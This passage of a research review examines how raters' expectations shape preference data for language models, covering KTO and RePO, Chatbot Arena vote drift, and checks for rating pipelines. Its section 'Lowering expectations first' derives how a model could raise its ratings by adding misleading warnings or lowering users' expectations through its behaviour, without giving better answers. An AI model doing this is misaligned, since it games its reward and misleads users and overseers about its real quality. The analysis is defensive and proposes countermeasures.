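where α is a scaling constant and μ is the model that originally wrote the answer. The first term is the same kind of ratio as KTO's r. The second depends on how likely the trained model is to continue as the original did. Regret is low when the trained model favours both the step and what followed it. Adding a constant to every reward leaves this estimate unchanged, which avoids the bias towards seeking or avoiding an ending.

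| Test and model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests), 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard, 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths), 1.7 billion | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K, 4 billion | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |

RePO beat DPO in all four rows, but KTO beat RePO in three of them. KTO explains raters' choices by gains and losses and RePO explains them by regret, yet the two methods score within four points of each other. We can't tell from scores like these which explanation is true of raters.

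In another experiment, the researchers cut the endings off correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse, assuming people would judge them that way. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised DPO's GSM8K score by 5.2 points for the smaller model and left RePO's almost unchanged. They take this to mean that RePO already has the human tendency built in, although they didn't ask people to judge the shortened solutions.

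### Whose reference point is it?

None of these methods measures what a rater expected. KTO's z₀ would be the same whether every user had expected a brilliant answer or a terrible one. It also can't turn a thumbs-down into a thumbs-up. In the January and June example, KTO makes answer B less likely whatever z₀ is, and z₀ affects only the size of the update. The user's expectation had already distorted the feedback by determining the label.

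Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is biased, but argue that a person's reference point would be too, because people give too much weight to the outputs they have rated recently. They call such losses "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" software, which engineers design around a machine's limits, and don't claim that a simple formula understands people. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that people misjudge a model's outputs the same way they misjudge gambles. They consider it impractical to measure people's perceptions over so many possible outputs.

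The better defence of the reference point, z₀, is that removing it lowered KTO's scores. But a loss can train a good model without describing raters correctly, and *Humanline* also helped with maths problems marked by a program, where no rater has expectations. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter because the model reasons in language. A simpler explanation is that a moving reference copy improves training whatever the source of the scores. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends KTO to computer code and still computes the reference point from the model's probabilities.

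### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence that people's standards for language models change comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and get answers from two models. They can vote for either answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad, and they see the models' names only after voting. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time.

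| What they held constant | Monthly change in "both are bad" votes |
|---|---|
| The two models | +1.71 points |
| The two models, with easy English prompts only | +1.30 |
| The two models and the voter's general strictness | +1.90 |
| The same voter judging the same two models | +2.30 |
| The two models, counting only each voter's first vote | +1.25 per month of arrival |

A rise of 1.71 points a month is large, since "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total. The share rose for all fourteen pairs of models that received plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Meanwhile, the models on the site improved enough that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total at the start and 20.6% at the end. This looks like the hedonic treadmill, in which people's satisfaction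 stays about the same as their income rises.

Choices between the two answers showed a different pattern. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January, as we'd expect if a rising standard cancels out in a comparison. The stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points during 2023, but there were few votes then.

The rising standard can still affect a ranking that counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If 64% of votes are decisive, it scores about 61% overall. If 14 percentage points of those votes become "both are bad", it scores about 58%, and the two models look closer even though nobody has changed their mind about which is better.

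Voters may have become harsher because they expected more. They didn't know which models they were judging, so they could only have compared the answers with what they expected from chatbots in general. That expectation doesn't seem to depend on what they saw last, since voters were no harsher after meeting a stronger model in the previous round. A baseline that changes slowly fits this better, such as Helson's adaptation level or a belief that forms gradually.

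But Chen and colleagues don't know which other AI systems each voter had used. The average model on the site improved at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the rise equally well. For example, voters may have become better at spotting mistakes. The log identifies voters by network address, which several people can share, and contains no prompts or answers. The rise barely shrank when the researchers controlled for language, topic and difficulty, but users may have started asking harder questions in ways that these labels don't capture.

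### When people know which model they have

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, changed expectations directly. They gave 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models for three tasks, such as drafting a job-related message. A page shown beforehand described the real model, a better one or a worse one. Before starting, people who had read about a better model rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read about a worse one rated it at 4.79.

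After using it, the undersold group raised their ratings and the oversold group lowered theirs, but the oversold group's ratings were still higher. If the final ratings had been outcome minus expectation, the undersold group's should have been higher.

Suppose one person expects a model to be an 8, another expects a 4, and it is really a 6. If each moves their expectation halfway towards what they saw, the first now expects a 7 and the second a 5. The second person was pleasantly surprised but still gives the lower rating. A rating of the model in general measures this revised expectation, while a thumbs-up on a single answer may be closer to measuring the surprise.

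Morabito and colleagues also found that the change in people's ratings depended on whether the model had met their expectations and on how confident they felt using it, not on the quality of the work they produced. This is weaker evidence that ratings report surprise than it sounds, because a rating meant to report value can also change with surprise. In the example, both people are only trying to say how good the model is, but their ratings change by −1 and +1, half of each person's surprise.

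Outside the laboratory, a new model changes both the product and what users expect of it. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots and classified the sentiment of those that mentioned only one model. For OpenAI's models, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. For Anthropic's, it fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27%. If rising expectations of chatbots were the only cause, the negative share should have risen for both companies. The posts also show a backlash against GPT-5 and a recovery around GPT-5.1, but people who post on Reddit aren't a stable panel of raters.

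Complaints after a release can also be about something other than the model's quality. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied the protests when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users found the new model worse, but many also objected to losing the right to choose, or described the old model as a colleague taken away from them. Treating these users' thumbs-down clicks as ratings of particular answers would misinterpret their complaints.

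There is less evidence on how the order of items affects ratings. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports recency effects when raters hear spoken answers in sequence. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that several very subjective texts in a row made the next one seem less subjective, but this is a single person's remark, and the texts weren't chatbot answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters under strain come to prefer soothing answers, but says that testing this requires direct evidence from raters or controlled experiments.

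In the most useful experiment, researchers would change what raters expect from a language model, have them judge identical answers, and train a model on those judgments. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Chen and colleagues propose the first half, in which people see stronger or weaker AI and then all rate the same saved answers.

### Lowering expectations first

If a rater reports outcome minus expectation, a model can raise its score without improving its answers. Suppose the rater expects an answer worth 6 and the model gives one, for a score of 0. If the model first said "I'm not very good at this kind of question" and this lowered the rater's expectation to 3, the same answer would score 3.

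| | Reaction to the warning | Reaction to the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | – | 6 − 6 = 0 | 0 |
| Warning, user rates both | 3 − 6 = −3 | 6 − 3 = +3 | 0 |
| Warning, user rates only the answer | not recorded | 6 − 3 = +3 | +3 |

The middle row shows why complete prediction errors are safe to add up. The warning is bad news, and if the user can report that too, it cancels the later good surprise and the model gains nothing. A single thumbs-up at the end leaves out the bad news, so the model can gain by giving the warning. Even if the user subtracts only half of their expectation, the warning still earns the model 1.5 points.

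Side-by-side comparison doesn't necessarily prevent this. The shared expectation cancels because the rater forms it before reading either answer. But a warning inside one answer lowers the expectation for that answer alone, so b differs between the two answers. In a group of answers to one prompt, the ones with warnings would score above the group's average for the same reason.

A model could also lower users' expectations through its behaviour. If model A gives answers of quality 4 and then 8, while model B gives two answers of quality 7, B's answers are better in total (14 against 12). But a user who rates only the second answer, and rates it relative to the first, gives A +4 and B 0.

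All of this is a derivation, and no study appears to show a language model learning from human feedback to lower people's expectations. The experiment by Morabito and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that doing so would always raise ratings, because people who had been told that their model was weak still rated it lower afterwards. A low expectation can make an answer a nicer surprise, but it can also make the answer look worse, and ratings rise only if the first effect is stronger. However, the warning in the experiment came from a web page and covered the whole model instead of one answer.

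Users need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, so penalising every warning would be a mistake. A designer could penalise only inaccurate warnings. Separate raters would score the answer with the warning removed, and the designer would compare their scores with what the warning led people to expect. A model would lose points if its warning predicted a 3 and the answer scored a 6, but not if the answer scored a 3.

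### Checks for people who collect ratings

The most useful check is probably for a company to save a set of prompts with their answers, mix them unlabelled into every month's work, and see whether their ratings change. The answers stay the same, so any shift comes from the raters or the rating page. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this with models that hadn't changed. Based on each model's own votes, 17 of the 18 seemed to be getting worse, by an average of 1.40 points a month. When the researchers estimated the drift from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average decline fell to 0.19 points.

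A company needs about 1,000 ratings of these anchor items in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejections from 17% to 22%. It should spread them over several weeks, because everyone rates more harshly in some weeks than in others. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and corrected figures. If users now need more from a chatbot, the corrected figures alone would hide a real drop in their satisfaction.

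They also suggest asking two questions about every pair: which answer is better, and whether each one is acceptable. An expectation that applies equally to both answers doesn't affect the choice between them, and the acceptability question shows where the rater's standard is. Comparisons are also quicker. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which had people assess legal work, a comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes and a detailed scoring form took 4.73. But comparisons have problems too. People preferred the better document 66.9% of the time, and under one assumption, about two-thirds of the margin above 50% chance was associated with length.

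Software makes it easy to randomize the order of answers. *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for evaluating translations, shuffles the order of the models for each document by default. A brilliant answer can still make the next one look dull, but shuffling keeps the same model from always coming next. Old and new versions of a model should appear unnamed in the same sessions, so that raters bring the same expectations to both.

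A company can test whether raters subtract their expectations by asking them to forecast their rating after they read the prompt but before they see the answer. Suppose other people have judged two answers equally good in side-by-side comparisons. If raters who forecast an 8 give an average of 4, and raters who forecast a 4 give an average of 6, then a forecast 4 points higher has lowered the rating by 2 points, so raters are subtracting about half of their forecast. If the forecast makes no difference, they are reporting value. If higher forecasts go with higher ratings, high expectations are making the answer look better.

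Harsh raters may also be pessimists, so it's better to vary expectations at random, for example by giving raters different descriptions of the same model. Asking raters for a forecast might itself prompt them to compare what they get with what they expected, so a company should ask only half of them and check whether the other half give similar scores.

Finally, raters can re-rate answers they judged before, though they will disagree with themselves quite often. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. Such changes suggest a shift in standards if they go mostly in one direction. Suppose a rater re-rates 100 answers they once liked and 100 they once disliked. If 20 of each change, the rater is inconsistent but no stricter. If 35 of the liked answers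 become disliked and only 5 go the other way, their standard has risen. The sample has to include both kinds because if it included only answers the rater used to like, every change would be toward dislike.
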